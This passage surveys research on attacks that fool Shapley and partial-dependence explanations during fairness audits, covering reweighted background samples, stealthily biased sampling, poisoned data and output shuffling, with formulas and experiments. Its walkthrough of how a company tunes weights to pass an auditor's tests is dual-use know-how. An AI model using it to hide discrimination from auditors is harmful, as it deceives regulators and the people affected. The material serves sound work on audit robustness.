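To manipulate the background data, someone needs the full records, the ability to run the model, and responsibility for selecting the sample. They don't need any control over the model, so an employee in a compliance department could do it without the developers' knowledge. Other known attacks on Shapley explanations require different kinds of control.

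The best-known attack changes the model. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited the artificial composite records that explanation methods feed to a model (LIME is another method that explains a prediction by altering the input). They trained a detector to recognize these records and built it into the model, which then makes discriminatory decisions about real people but harmless ones about the composite records. The adversary must control the deployed model and have a sample of realistic input data to train the detector.

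Shuffling attacks change the outputs after the model has produced them. In *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2024), the adversary is a distributor or broker who hosts someone else's model. The adversary sorts a batch of scores and reassigns them, for instance by giving all the highest ones to men. This requires control of the outputs and knowledge of each person's protected feature, but not access to the training data or the model's internals. Yuan and Dasgupta argue that exact Shapley values can never detect the attack, because reordering a batch leaves its average unchanged, though the estimates that real software computes can sometimes detect it. The attack creates the discrimination it conceals, whereas reweighting the background only conceals discrimination already present in the model's outputs.

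*The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) describes a later version of the attack, which repeatedly swaps people who are close together in the ranking, with a chosen probability each time. The adversary again needs only the scores and everyone's protected feature, so it could be whoever runs the logging or reporting system. This attack also changes the fairness measures. In one test on diabetes data, it moved the demographic parity gap from 0.47 to −0.01. An auditor who received those outputs would find almost no gap to explain and might never ask for Shapley values.

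The last type of attack changes how the data represents a feature. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept the model fixed and grouped ages into ranges before computing the explanation. For one person in US census data, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth. The adversary must control the data preparation to do this. The researchers see the attack as having an advantage over biased sampling, because analysts often group ages for innocent reasons, while an auditor may prohibit biased sampling as explicit manipulation.

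A company can hide biased sampling of the background data because drawing a sample is a routine step, and a company that reweights the data never has to show anyone the weights. An auditor can at least ask why the company grouped ages in a particular way. If the auditor asks about the sample, the company will say that it drew the records at random, and nothing in the records contradicts this.

### An auditor who can run the model

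The least convincing part of the two-party audit is that the auditor is allowed to run the model on any input but uses this ability only to compute Shapley values. In the hiring example, the auditor could take one of the ten B men it received, change his sex to female and see the output fall from 0.6 to 0.2. Since nothing else in the record changed, the model must use sex.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that an examiner must be able to query the model to check whether a post-hoc explanation reflects its behavior. They argue that an examiner with that access no longer needs the explanation and should test the model directly. They suggest computing fairness measures such as demographic parity on an independent dataset that the examiner chooses.

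That suggestion wouldn't settle the dispute, because the auditor has already measured the gap and the company doesn't deny it. They disagree about the cause, and changing only the sex in a record does address that.

The company could respond by sending only A men. Changing an A man's sex has no effect, because the model discriminates only among people with a referral. The auditor would have to think of adding a referral as well. Three yes-or-no features give only eight possible inputs, so the auditor could try them all, but real models often have dozens of features. A model with the detector of Slack and colleagues might also detect the altered records and not discriminate on them.

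A second limit is that such a test shows that the model uses sex for a particular person, but not how much of the gap between all women and all men is due to it. To measure that, the auditor needs a representative set of records, which the company controls. The direct test is enough if any explicit use of sex is forbidden, which makes the attack much less effective, but an auditor who has to judge how large the effect is still depends on the company's choice of records.

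### Motives and known cases

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative uses of explanations from adversarial ones. Developers who are debugging their own model want the most informative explanation possible. But if a bank refuses a loan and the customer suspects discrimination, the bank is better off with an explanation that the customer cannot contest. The audit in Laberge and colleagues' paper is adversarial in this sense, because the company could lose its permission to deploy if the explanation is honest.

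*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou) sorts the possible motives for manipulating explanations into three kinds. The first is avoiding liability, for example by hiding discrimination or shifting blame for errors, as when a carmaker presents an accident as the driver's fault. The second is promoting the provider's beliefs. An organization that favors strict immigration rules could stress the role of language skills in a model of successful integration and play down the role of government support. The third is profit. Someone who rejects a job applicant for lacking Python skills could show an advertisement for a Python course next to the explanation.

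Only the first motive appears in the audit, but the others could also influence the choice of a reference group. Goethals and colleagues describe a company that gives unwelcome applicants reasons they can't change, such as their age, and gives preferred applicants reasons they can act on. The company could produce the age-based reasons by comparing unwelcome applicants with much younger or older people. A provider might also have a benign motive, such as avoiding an explanation that would reinforce a stereotype.

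Goethals and colleagues are mostly concerned with providers who pick the most convenient of several technically correct explanations. An attribution from a reweighted background is correct for the records in the sample but not for the group they are supposed to represent. The company has to misrepresent how it chose the records, which goes beyond picking a favorable method.

These scenarios are all hypothetical, and Laberge, Bordt, Goethals, Lafargue and their colleagues don't report any real company manipulating background data. Lafargue and colleagues do mention two real parallels. Volkswagen designed cars to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them, and researchers have documented that Meta's models behaved inconsistently during audits. The Volkswagen case is much closer to the attack on the model than to manipulating background data, because the car itself behaved differently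 under test. But it shows that a large company was willing to deceive a regulator by technical means when the stakes were high and the regulator relied on a predictable test.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence about how common it is to manipulate background data, because an auditor without the full data would have no obvious reason to suspect a company that did it competently.

### What the law leaves to the explainer

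Choosing the reference group is different from choosing which of its members to sample. In the audit, both sides agree on the group, so there is a correct answer that the company's sample misrepresents. Often there is no such agreement. In a toy example, Bordt and colleagues explain the same decision twice, first against the person's own population group and then against the whole dataset, and almost all of the attribution moves from one feature to another. They argue that even an examiner with the source code and the training data often couldn't say which reference data is right.

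US lending law explicitly leaves some of this choice to the lender. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal. As of August 2026, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, describes two acceptable methods for selecting these reasons in credit scoring systems. In both, the lender identifies the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average, which is taken over either applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark or all applicants. Lenders may use any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either one.

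These are two different backgrounds. If a scoring system simply adds up points, the shortfall on each factor is the size of that factor's interventional Shapley value. Suppose the passing mark is 60 and an applicant scores 40:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, applicants near the passing mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 35 | **15** | 26 | 6 |
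| Income | 15 | 20 | 5 | 25 | **10** |
| Length of residence | 5 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 67 | 27 | 60 | 20 |

This person's biggest problem is payment history when compared with all applicants, but income when compared with those who barely passed, because in this made-up population that group tends to offset a weaker payment history with a higher income. The lender may use either method. A real scoring system can have many more factors, and the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant, so the choice of group can also determine which factors appear in the letter.

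The discretion has limits. The lender's reasons must accurately describe factors it scored, and it may not omit any principal reason for the refusal. The interpretation also does not let a lender choose individual members of the group. Because an average over selected applicants differs from an average over all applicants, a secretly reweighted background would have to qualify as an alternative method with substantially similar results. Goethals and colleagues call the selection of explanations "completely unregulated", which is too strong for US lending.

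US law also limits what the company gains by showing that its model doesn't use sex directly. Lafargue and colleagues cite *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled that a hiring process can be illegal because of its unequal results, even if the employer doesn't use the protected feature. Under that ruling, a small attribution for sex is not a complete defense, and the employer must also show that its criteria are related to the job.

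Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact claims. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped, like other agencies. According to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, two organizations sued in October because the CFPB eliminated or narrowed three lending protections in Regulation B.

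This makes a federal agency less likely to start an inquiry because of a gap in outcomes alone. But if only the direct use of sex counts as discrimination, the attribution of sex matters more in any inquiry that does take place, and a company has more reason to falsify it.

Lafargue and colleagues cite Article 9 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and reduce risks but does not determine who selects records for an assessor. Article 74 and Annex VII are more relevant because they cover who may see the data. As adopted in 2024, Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems where they need it for their work. Annex VII gives a similar right to notified bodies, the independent organizations that assess some systems before they reach the market.

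These powers resemble those of the supervisory authority in the three-party audit. For most high-risk uses, however, including hiring and credit scoring, the Act lets providers assess their own systems without a notified body. A private auditor the provider hires to help has no right to the full dataset under these provisions and has to work with the records the provider agrees to share.

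## Early experiments with selected and altered data

The reweighting attack by Laberge and colleagues grew out of two earlier lines of research. In one, a company picks real records that make its decisions look fair. In the other, it edits the records until they produce the explanation it wants.

### Picking records that look fair

Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2020), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, considered a company that makes unfair decisions but publishes part of its data, including decisions, as evidence that it treats two groups equally. Anyone can compute the demographic parity gap from the published records, so the company has to choose records that hide the gap.

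Their simplest example is a lender. Incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the lender approves members of a favored group if their income is above 0.3 and everyone else if it is above 0.5. It therefore approves 70% of one group and 50% of the other. To hide this in a sample of 200 people, it can publish equal numbers of approvals:

| | Typical honest sample | Published sample |
|---|---|---|
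| Favored group, approved | 70 | 60 |
| Favored group, refused | 30 | 40 |
| Other group, approved | 50 | 60 |
| Other group, refused | 50 | 40 |
| Gap in approval rates | 0.2 | 0 |

The easy way to do this is to draw the required number of people at random from each of the four categories, which statisticians call case-control sampling. But this also changes the mix of incomes, ages and other traits associated with approval, so someone who knows the population's makeup may notice.

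Fukuchi and colleagues therefore looked for the sample that has the required counts and otherwise resembles the full data as closely as possible. They measured resemblance by the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another. Let νᵢ be the chance that record *i* appears in an honest sample, which is the same for every record, and let μᵢ be its chance in the manipulated sample. The problem is then

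$$\min_{\mu}\;W(\mu,\nu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i:\,s_i=s,\;y_i=y}\mu_i=k(s,y)$$

where *s* is the group, *y* is the decision and *k*(*s*, *y*) is the number of people the company wants with that combination. The distance itself is

$$W(\mu,\nu)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}d(x_i,x_j)\,\pi_{ij}$$

where π*ᵢⱼ* is the amount of probability that moves between records *i* and *j*, and *d* is the squared distance between their features. Moving probability between similar people costs little. In the favored group, the cheapest change is to replace approved applicants just above the cutoff with refused applicants just below it.

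The problem is linear in the amounts moved, so a computer can find the exact optimum. The researchers solved it as a minimum-cost flow problem, in which goods are shipped through a network as cheaply as possible. Solving it took a few seconds for a few thousand records but became impractical at around 10,000. For larger datasets, they solved the problem on 30 random subsets of 4,000 records and averaged the resulting weights.

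### Whether anyone could tell

In the lending experiment, the detector had its own random sample of 200 applicants, without the lender's decisions. It compared incomes in the two samples with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It ran the test on all applicants and on each group separately, with a 5% false alarm rate. Fukuchi and colleagues assumed the detector knew that income was the only relevant feature, because tests on many features at once had proved very weak.

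Over 100 repetitions of the experiment, the published gap fell below 0.1. When the lender aimed for a 60% approval rate in both groups, each test flagged the sample about 5% of the time, no more often than it flagged an honest sample. This was the only target that did not increase the risk of detection. It requires the least distortion because it is the lender's true overall approval rate. Case-control sampling reduced the gap just as well, but the tests within each group detected it more often.

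The small samples made the company's manipulation much harder to detect. Because income determines the decision within each group, any sample with 40 refusals in the favored group must have 40% of that group below an income of 0.3. The true share is 30%, so the difference is at least 0.1. With about 100 people on each side, the test raises the alarm only when the difference reaches about 0.19. With 1,000 on each side, the threshold would be only 0.06, and the detector would almost always catch the company.

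A lender that decides partly by chance can hide much more. In a second version of the experiment, the probability of approval rose with income and was higher for the favored group. The lender could then aim for almost any approval rate between 25% and 95% without triggering the tests. Two people with the same income could receive different decisions, so the lender could swap one for the other without changing the incomes in the data. Reweighting a Shapley background also relies on swapping records that look alike to the auditor.

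Fukuchi and colleagues then used real data. COMPAS is a commercial score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica had found that it tended to give Black defendants higher scores than white defendants, and the researchers imagined an owner who wanted to hide this. They set aside 1,278 of 5,278 Florida records for the detector and published 2,000 of the remaining 4,000. They also trained classifiers on the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 US census records. In it, about 30% of men and 10% of women have high incomes. They again published 2,000 records.

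The manipulation greatly reduced the gap in both cases. With a suitable target (60% rated medium or high risk), the published COMPAS records were about as far from the detector's records as an honest sample would have been. This is weaker evidence than the lending experiment provided, because the detector only compared Wasserstein distances. The researchers left out formal tests on these datasets because tests on many features had very little power.

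They also proved a limit on how much a detector using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can outperform a coin flip, even if it knows the true distribution exactly. The limit falls as the Wasserstein distance falls, apart from a term that vanishes in large samples. So minimizing the distance is a sensible way to avoid detection by this test. But the theorem does not show that the limit is low for any given dataset, and it doesn't cover other tests.

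Fukuchi and colleagues concluded that the fraud is very difficult to detect in practice and that society needs other ways to certify the results of auditing tools. Their conclusion depends on the detector being unable to see the decisions for its own sample. A detector that could run the lender's model on its 200 applicants could estimate the gap directly, without the published records.

### Editing the records

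The other line of research began with partial dependence plots, which show a model's average output when one feature is fixed at each of its values in turn. In the hiring model, the plot for sex has two points, and the gap between them is 0.4 times the share of records with a referral. The gap is 0.2 if half the records have a referral, but falls to 0.04 if someone edits the data so that only a tenth do.

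Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, automated this kind of editing. The model stays fixed, and so does the column of the feature that the plot explains. The attacker changes the other columns to minimize a loss:

$$L(X)=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z}\big(PD(X,z)-T(z)\big)^2$$

Here *X* is the edited dataset, *Z* is the set of values on the horizontal axis, *PD* is the plot and *T* is the plot that the attacker wants. The researchers also ran "robustness checks" with no target, pushing the plot as far as possible from the original. They usually subtracted each plot's mean first, because otherwise the attack tended to shift the whole plot up or down without changing its shape much.

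One of their two methods is a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. Each "individual" in the population is a complete copy of the dataset, and the algorithm starts by adding random noise to every copy. It then repeats these steps:

1. Crossover: it combines columns from two copies to make a new one, for example the blood pressures from one and the heart rates from the other.
2. Mutation: it adds a little more random noise to the values, in proportion to how much each feature normally varies.
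3. Selection: it computes the plot for every copy and mostly keeps those with the lowest loss. A few of the best always survive.

This method requires only the ability to run the model, so it works on any model. An attacker can also apply it to explanations other than partial dependence by replacing the plot and leaving the rest unchanged.

The other method uses gradients and needs a model with derivatives, such as a neural network. For each value *Xᵢⱼ* in the dataset, it calculates how a small change would affect the loss:

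$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial X_{ij}}=\frac{2}{N|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z}\big(PD(X,z)-T(z)\big)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{ij}}\big(x_i^{(z)}\big)$$

where *N* is the number of records and *xᵢ*⁽ᶻ⁾ is record *i* with the explained feature set to *z*. The algorithm moves all the values a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. This is faster and more precise than waiting for useful mutations.

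### How far the plots moved

The experiments used two datasets. One was artificial, with the outcome

$$y=10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20(x_3-0.5)^2+10x_4+5x_5$$

and the researchers explained *x*₁, which interacts with *x*₂. The other was a set of heart disease records with five continuous and eight categorical features, where they explained the effect of age. They edited only the continuous features, because small random changes make no sense for categories.

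The researchers could use gradients to make neural networks' plots slope in whichever direction they chose on both datasets. They used the genetic algorithm to compare different kinds of models. The table gives the average results of the robustness checks on the heart data. The paper reports mean squared distances, whose square roots give the typical shift in the predicted probability.

| Model | Mean squared distance (millionths) | Typical shift (percentage points) |
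|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 798 | 2.8 |
| Neural network | 501 | 2.2 |
| Support vector machine | 451 | 2.1 |
| Nearest neighbors | 133 | 1.2 |
| Gradient boosting | 77 | 0.9 |
| Random forest | 20 | 0.4 |
| Linear model | 2 | 0.1 |

These shifts are small. A change of two or three points can reverse the slope of a nearly flat line, but it can't hide a strong effect. The order of the models is more informative than the size of the shifts. The linear model's results barely changed, as expected for a model without interactions.

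Baniecki and colleagues conclude that complex models are more vulnerable. For gradient boosting on the heart data, the squared distance rose from 1 millionth to 321 millionths as the number of trees rose from 10 to 320. For random forests it fell from 62 millionths to 13 millionths, so size alone does not explain the vulnerability. A random forest averages many separately trained trees, which makes its output more stable as it grows, while gradient boosting adds trees to correct the remaining errors. Adding irrelevant features to the data before training also made most of the neural networks easier to manipulate, though one became harder to manipulate on the artificial data.

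In one demonstration, an auditor wanted to know whether a support vector machine that predicted heart attacks relied on the patient's sex. After the researchers edited three other features, the plot was level at about 0.5 for both sexes. With different edits it reached about 0.7, which made the model look unfair. The two plots differ by much more than the 2-point shift for age in the table, so how much an attacker can achieve depends heavily on the feature.

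### From plots to SHAP

In *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, Baniecki and Biecek (2022) extended the approach to SHAP and tested it on prediction tasks from healthcare and finance. Their algorithm again works with any model. According to Laberge and colleagues, it was the first technique to fool SHAP by changing the background data. *ARES*, a summary of a research project funded by Poland's National Science Centre (NCN), illustrates the group's early results with manipulated SHAP attributions for tabular data and manipulated SHAP importance, an overall ranking of features, for a financial model.

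Editing gives an attacker more freedom than reweighting, which can only use records that already exist. Suppose every man in the hiring company's data is like B, with a referral but no qualification. The attribution of sex is then −0.2 for each of them, and no choice of weights can change the average. But if the company edits a man's record to remove the referral and add a qualification, the record becomes like A's, and its attribution goes to 0 while its output stays at 0.6.

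The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) puts biased sampling and edited data in the same category because both change the data behind an explanation but not the model. This is a reasonable way to sort attacks by what they change, but the two methods leave very different evidence of manipulation.

### Random noise against deliberate edits

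In a 2024 study of feature effects, Baniecki and colleagues showed that editing the data can change a partial dependence value by at most 2*B* times the total variation distance between the original and edited distributions, where *B* is the maximum absolute value of the model's output. This bound is often loose. For example, if the outputs lie between 0 and 1, a partial dependence value of 0.5 can't move by more than 0.5 anyway, so the bound adds no information once the distance exceeds 0.25.

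They proved similar bounds for two related explanations. Conditional dependence averages the model's output only over records whose value of the explained feature is close to the one in question. Its bound has the same form, but the distance is between the distributions of the other features among those records. Accumulated local effects add up the small changes in output as the feature increases, again using only records with nearby values at each step. Here the bound is

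$$2L\,(x-x_{\min})\,d$$

where *L* is the steepest slope of the model, *x*_min is the starting value and *d* is the largest such distance at any value of the feature. The bound grows with *x* because errors can accumulate along the way.

The experiments covered partial and conditional dependence for neural networks on three datasets: 768 diabetes records (Pima), 9,871 credit records (HELOC) and 5,000 artificial records. For each network, the researchers explained features of low, medium and high importance at three values each. They edited only the two most important of the other features, using either random noise or a genetic algorithm that evolved 100 copies of the dataset over 200 rounds.

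The genetic algorithm could drastically change the explanation in most cases on the diabetes data, but often failed to change it much on the artificial data. A failed attack doesn't prove that an explanation is safe from manipulation, because the algorithm may have missed a better solution.

Partial dependence was more robust on average than conditional dependence. One likely reason is that conditional dependence averages over fewer records, so each edited record has more effect on the average. Interventional Shapley values are built from partial dependence, and conditional Shapley values from conditional dependence. The study did not test Shapley values, but its results give no reason to think that switching to conditional values would protect an auditor from edited data.

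The researchers tested accumulated local effects only in a separate experiment, where they added noise to the networks' weights. Accumulated local effects often changed much less than the other two explanations, which the researchers count as a failure because an explanation should change when the model does.

### Why edited records look wrong

Random edits change each feature separately, but features in real data depend on one another. For example, noise might turn a 35-year-old with 12 years of work experience into a 31-year-old with 16 years, who would have started work at 15. After many more rounds, the record might describe a 24-year-old with 20 years of experience. Keeping every value within its original range, as the 2021 algorithm can do, wouldn't prevent this, because both numbers are ordinary on their own.

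Crossover can make the problem worse by combining an age from one edited copy with the experience from another. In the 2021 version, every copy starts with the same people in the same order, so crossover alone wouldn't combine values from different people. The mismatches come from noise that accumulates separately in each copy.

The 2021 study reported that its edits barely changed the data. In the demonstration on sex, the average Jensen-Shannon distance between the original and edited features was about 0.025, where 0 means identical distributions. But this measure compares one feature at a time. If the ages were shuffled among all the records, the distance would still be zero, even though many records could then have impossible combinations of features.

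Laberge and colleagues found clearer problems when they used a genetic algorithm to alter SHAP backgrounds. They plotted the real and edited records along the two directions in which the real data varies most. On COMPAS, many edited records lay outside the region containing the real ones. A model's outputs for such records are unpredictable, so the attacker can't be sure they will still look normal. The algorithm also had no penalty for moving away from the original data, and the auditor's statistical tests often detected the manipulation. Baniecki and colleagues had suggested such a penalty as future work in 2021, and had assumed that the auditor had no access to the original data.

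An auditor can also detect edited records in a simpler way, by checking a few against application forms or medical files and finding that the numbers don't match. Unedited records of real people pass this check no matter how the company selected them.

Laberge and colleagues combined the two approaches. They targeted a SHAP attribution, as Baniecki and Biecek had, and used Fukuchi and colleagues' method of putting unequal weights on real records while keeping the Wasserstein distance small. Fukuchi and colleagues had measured that distance on features because their detector had access to features but not decisions. The auditor of a Shapley explanation has everyone's outputs but few people's features, so Laberge and colleagues measured it on outputs instead.

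## The experiment that reweights real records

Laberge and colleagues treated the choice of background records as an optimization problem. The company assigns each record a probability of being sampled. It chooses these probabilities to bring the sensitive feature's attribution toward zero, with a penalty for changing the distribution of the model's outputs, which the auditor can check.

### The objective

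The company chooses the weights ω that solve

$$\min_{\omega}\;\beta\sum_{j=1}^{N}\omega_j\,\psi_j+\lambda\,W(\mathcal B,\mathcal B_\omega)$$

Here *N* is the number of records in the background group, ψⱼ is the per-record attribution of the sensitive feature, 𝓑 is the original background with equal weights, and 𝓑_ω is the reweighted one. The number β is the sign of the attribution before manipulation. If sex has a negative attribution, β is −1, and minimizing the first term pushes the attribution up toward zero. The positive number λ sets the size of the penalty.

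Because the attribution is linear in the weights, the company needs only one number per background record. It first draws *M* foreground records honestly and keeps them fixed. Then it computes the local Shapley value for every foreground-background pair and averages over the foreground. The SHAP library doesn't return values for individual pairs, so Laberge and colleagues patched its code to extract them and wrote their own version of the tree algorithm in C++. Laberge notes in the doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Additive Explanations of Machine Learning Models through Increased Alignment* (2024) that computing these values can take a long time, but the company only has to do it once.

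The penalty is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of outputs:

$$W(\mathcal B,\mathcal B_\omega)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\big|f(z_i)-f(z_j)\big|\,\pi_{ij}$$

where πᵢⱼ is the amount of weight that moves from record *i* to record *j*. Every record starts with a weight of 1/*N* and ends with ωⱼ. Moving a tenth of the total weight between records whose outputs differ by 0.5 costs 0.05.

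The records' features don't appear in this formula, so the company can replace one man with a very different man without adding to the distance if the model gives them the same output. Besides the auditor's limited view, Laberge gives another reason for measuring distance on outputs, which is that it preserves the demographic parity gap. The average output of the background can't change by more than the Wasserstein distance, so if the distance is small, the attributions will still add up to roughly the gap the auditor has already calculated.

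Laberge and colleagues set no fixed target for the attribution and use λ to control how far it shifts, whereas Fukuchi and colleagues first fixed their target and then minimized the distance.

### What lambda trades off

We can think of λ as the price of changing an output. Suppose the honest attribution is negative. Moving weight from record *i* to record *j* is then worthwhile if

$$\psi_j-\psi_i>\lambda\,\big|f(z_i)-f(z_j)\big|$$

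so a high λ allows only swaps between records with nearly equal outputs, and a low λ allows more distant ones.

The hiring model's background, which contains four kinds of men, shows the effect. The company can always replace B men with A men, because the model gives both the same output. Replacing a C man with an A man improves the attribution by 0.2 but changes the output by 0.4, so the company benefits only if λ is below 0.5.

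| | Output | Attribution of sex | Original weight | Weight if λ > 0.5 | Weight if λ < 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: qualification only | 0.6 | 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| B: referral only | 0.6 | −0.2 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| C: both | 1.0 | −0.2 | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| D: neither | 0.2 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| **Overall attribution of sex** | | | **−0.1** | **−0.05** | **0** |
| **Average output** | | | **0.6** | **0.6** | **0.5** |
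| **Wasserstein distance** | | | **0** | **0** | **0.1** |

With the higher λ, the company halves the attribution without changing the outputs. With the lower λ, it removes the attribution, but the background no longer includes anyone with an output of 1.0, which an auditor would soon notice. Real data has many more records, so the attribution falls in many small steps as λ decreases.

The first term contains the signed attribution, not its absolute value, so the optimization doesn't stop when the attribution reaches zero. If some men have positive per-record attributions and λ is very low, the solution can overshoot and make the model appear to favor women. The company therefore has to compare the attributions' absolute values when it chooses λ.

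### Solving it as a flow

Laberge and colleagues proved that the problem is equivalent to a minimum-cost flow, the same type of shipping problem that Fukuchi and colleagues had used. The network has two copies of every background record, one on the left and one on the right, and *N* units of goods travel from a source to a sink:

- Each unit goes first from the source to a record on the left, at a cost of βψⱼ. The number of units that pass through this record, divided by *N*, will be its new weight.
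- It then travels to a record on the right, at a cost of λ times the difference between the two records' outputs.
- Finally it continues to the sink for free. Only one unit can leave from each record on the right, which reproduces the original equal weights.

The cheapest way to ship all the goods gives the best weights. Standard algorithms can find it in polynomial time. The running time grows as about the 2.5th power of the number of records, so ten times as many records take about 300 times as long.

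This was manageable for COMPAS and Communities, but not for the two larger datasets. For those, the researchers drew five random subsets of 2,000 background records, solved the problem on each, and averaged the weights. Records in none of the subsets got a weight of zero.

The problem as published also has a simpler solution, which follows from the definitions. Because nothing limits how much weight a single record can receive, the company can take each original record *i* separately and give its share of the weight to whichever record *j* has the lowest value of βψⱼ + λ|*f*(*z*ᵢ) − *f*(*z*ⱼ)|. This produces the same optimum as the flow algorithm.

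The weights can also be very uneven. Within a narrow range of outputs, all the weight goes to the record with the most convenient attribution, and its neighbors get none. The exponential weights that minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence, by contrast, leave every record with some weight. If only 500 records shared the weight equally, a sample of 200 drawn with replacement would contain about 40 pairs of identical records, while an honest sample from a group of 20,000 would contain about one. To avoid so many duplicates, a careful company would cap each record's weight, which would make a flow algorithm necessary.

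### Searching for an attack that passes the tests

The company doesn't know in advance which λ is low enough to be useful and high enough to be safe. It finds out by playing the auditor's part:

1. It starts with a high λ and computes the weights.
2. It draws 100 samples of *M* records with these weights and runs the auditor's statistical tests on each.
3. If fewer than 10 of the 100 samples trigger an alarm, and the attribution is closer to zero than in any earlier acceptable solution, it keeps the weights.
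4. It lowers λ and repeats the procedure.

At the end, it draws one sample with the best weights and sends it to the auditor. In an example with the Adult data, the search covered λ from about 1 to 100.

Honest samples triggered the alarm 4% to 5% of the time, so the company's limit of 10% is about twice the normal rate. The company estimates the alarm rate for its weights from only 100 draws, which gives a standard error of 3 percentage points near the limit. Because it picks the most aggressive weights that pass, their true alarm rate may be a little above 10%.

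The procedure assumes that the company knows which tests the auditor will run. It accepts the attack only if the detection rate is low, so the experiments measure how far the attribution can fall under that condition.

### A hiring study with invented applicants

Laberge and colleagues first tried the attack on 6,000 artificial applicants for a job that involves carrying heavy objects. They based the applicants' bodies on a published study of 468 men and women. Men were on average 177 cm tall and women 163 cm, both with a standard deviation of 7 cm. Muscle mass in kilograms was 0.186 times height for men and 0.128 times height for women, plus random variation. The chance of being hired was

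$$P(\text{hired})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\{100\cdot\mathbb 1(H<160)-0.3(M-28)\}}$$

where *H* is height and *M* is muscle mass (not the sample size here). Applicants under 160 cm had practically no chance, and for the others the chance rose with muscle mass. For a man of average height and typical muscle mass for that height it was 81%, and for the corresponding woman about 11%. A third of the women were too short to be considered at all. In total, 73% of the men and 11% of the women were hired.

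Sex doesn't appear in the formula, so a perfect model of these decisions wouldn't use it. But the trained model used it as a stand-in for height and strength. Laberge describes this as a shortcut that turns indirect discrimination into direct discrimination. Without manipulation, the attribution of sex was large and negative, so this model would probably fail the audit.

Retraining the model without sex might take the company months for a real system, while picking 100 men for a misleading background took a few minutes. With the new background, the attribution to sex almost disappeared and the attribution to height grew. The efficiency property requires the attributions to add up to the whole gap, so the part no longer attributed to sex had to be attributed to other features. Height was ideal for this because it is a legitimate requirement for the job.

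The sampled men's outputs also closely followed the distribution of all men's outputs. The match was closer than with the two competing methods, brute-force resampling and a genetic algorithm, even though those methods reduced the attribution less.

### Four real datasets

The main experiments used four datasets common in fairness research. In each, the foreground was the group with lower average outputs and the background was the other group. The table shows the gap between the two groups' average outputs, averaged over the models of each type, and the median reduction in the absolute value of the sensitive feature's attribution.

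| Dataset | Records | The model predicts | Sensitive feature | Gap | Median cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,150 defendants in Florida | Reoffending within two years | Race (Black or white) | −0.11 to −0.12 | About 90% |
| Adult Income | 48,842 people in the 1994 US census | Income above $50,000 | Gender | −0.19 to −0.20 | About 50% |
| Marketing | 41,175 customers of a Portuguese bank | Opening a term deposit | Age (30 to 60, or outside that range) | −0.10 to −0.11 | About 90% |
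| Communities | 1,994 US communities | Violent crime below the median | Whether at least 90% of residents are white | −0.50 to −0.54 | About 50% |

The researchers trained random forests, gradient-boosted trees (with the XGBoost library) and neural networks, each on five different splits of the data into training and test sets. Marketing and Communities have too many features for the exact algorithm, whose running time doubles with each added feature. The faster alternative works only for tree-based models, so the researchers didn't attack neural networks on those two datasets.

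That leaves 50 models. The paper reports 46 attacks, with samples of 200 records, and doesn't explain why the other four are missing. Each dataset had only 10 or 15 models, so the missing attacks could make a dataset's median noticeably too high if all four were failures on that dataset, but would matter little if they were spread out.

The results varied widely even within a dataset. The typical cut on Adult and Communities was 50%, but the best attack on each reached 90%. Laberge and colleagues explain this partly by luck. The earlier analysis suggests, more specifically, that the company can gain more when records with similar outputs have very different per-record attributions, which depends on the interactions the model has learned. A company whose model is hard to manipulate might therefore get a better result by retraining it on a different part of the data.

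*Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, the conference abstract of the same work by Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, reports a decrease of "up to" 90%. That wording understates the results on COMPAS and Marketing, where 90% was the median decrease, and is too optimistic as a summary of Adult and Communities, where most attacks fell well short of 90%.

The best-known example is a gradient-boosted model trained on the Adult data. Gender had the most negative attribution of the 11 features before the attack and the sixth most negative afterwards. An auditor looking at the manipulated chart would therefore see gender behind features that an employer or a bank could defend more easily.

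### What relative cuts and ranks measure

The percentages above are relative reductions. If Φₛ is the honest attribution and Φₛ′ is the manipulated one, the reduction is

$$R=1-\frac{|\Phi_s'|}{|\Phi_s|}$$

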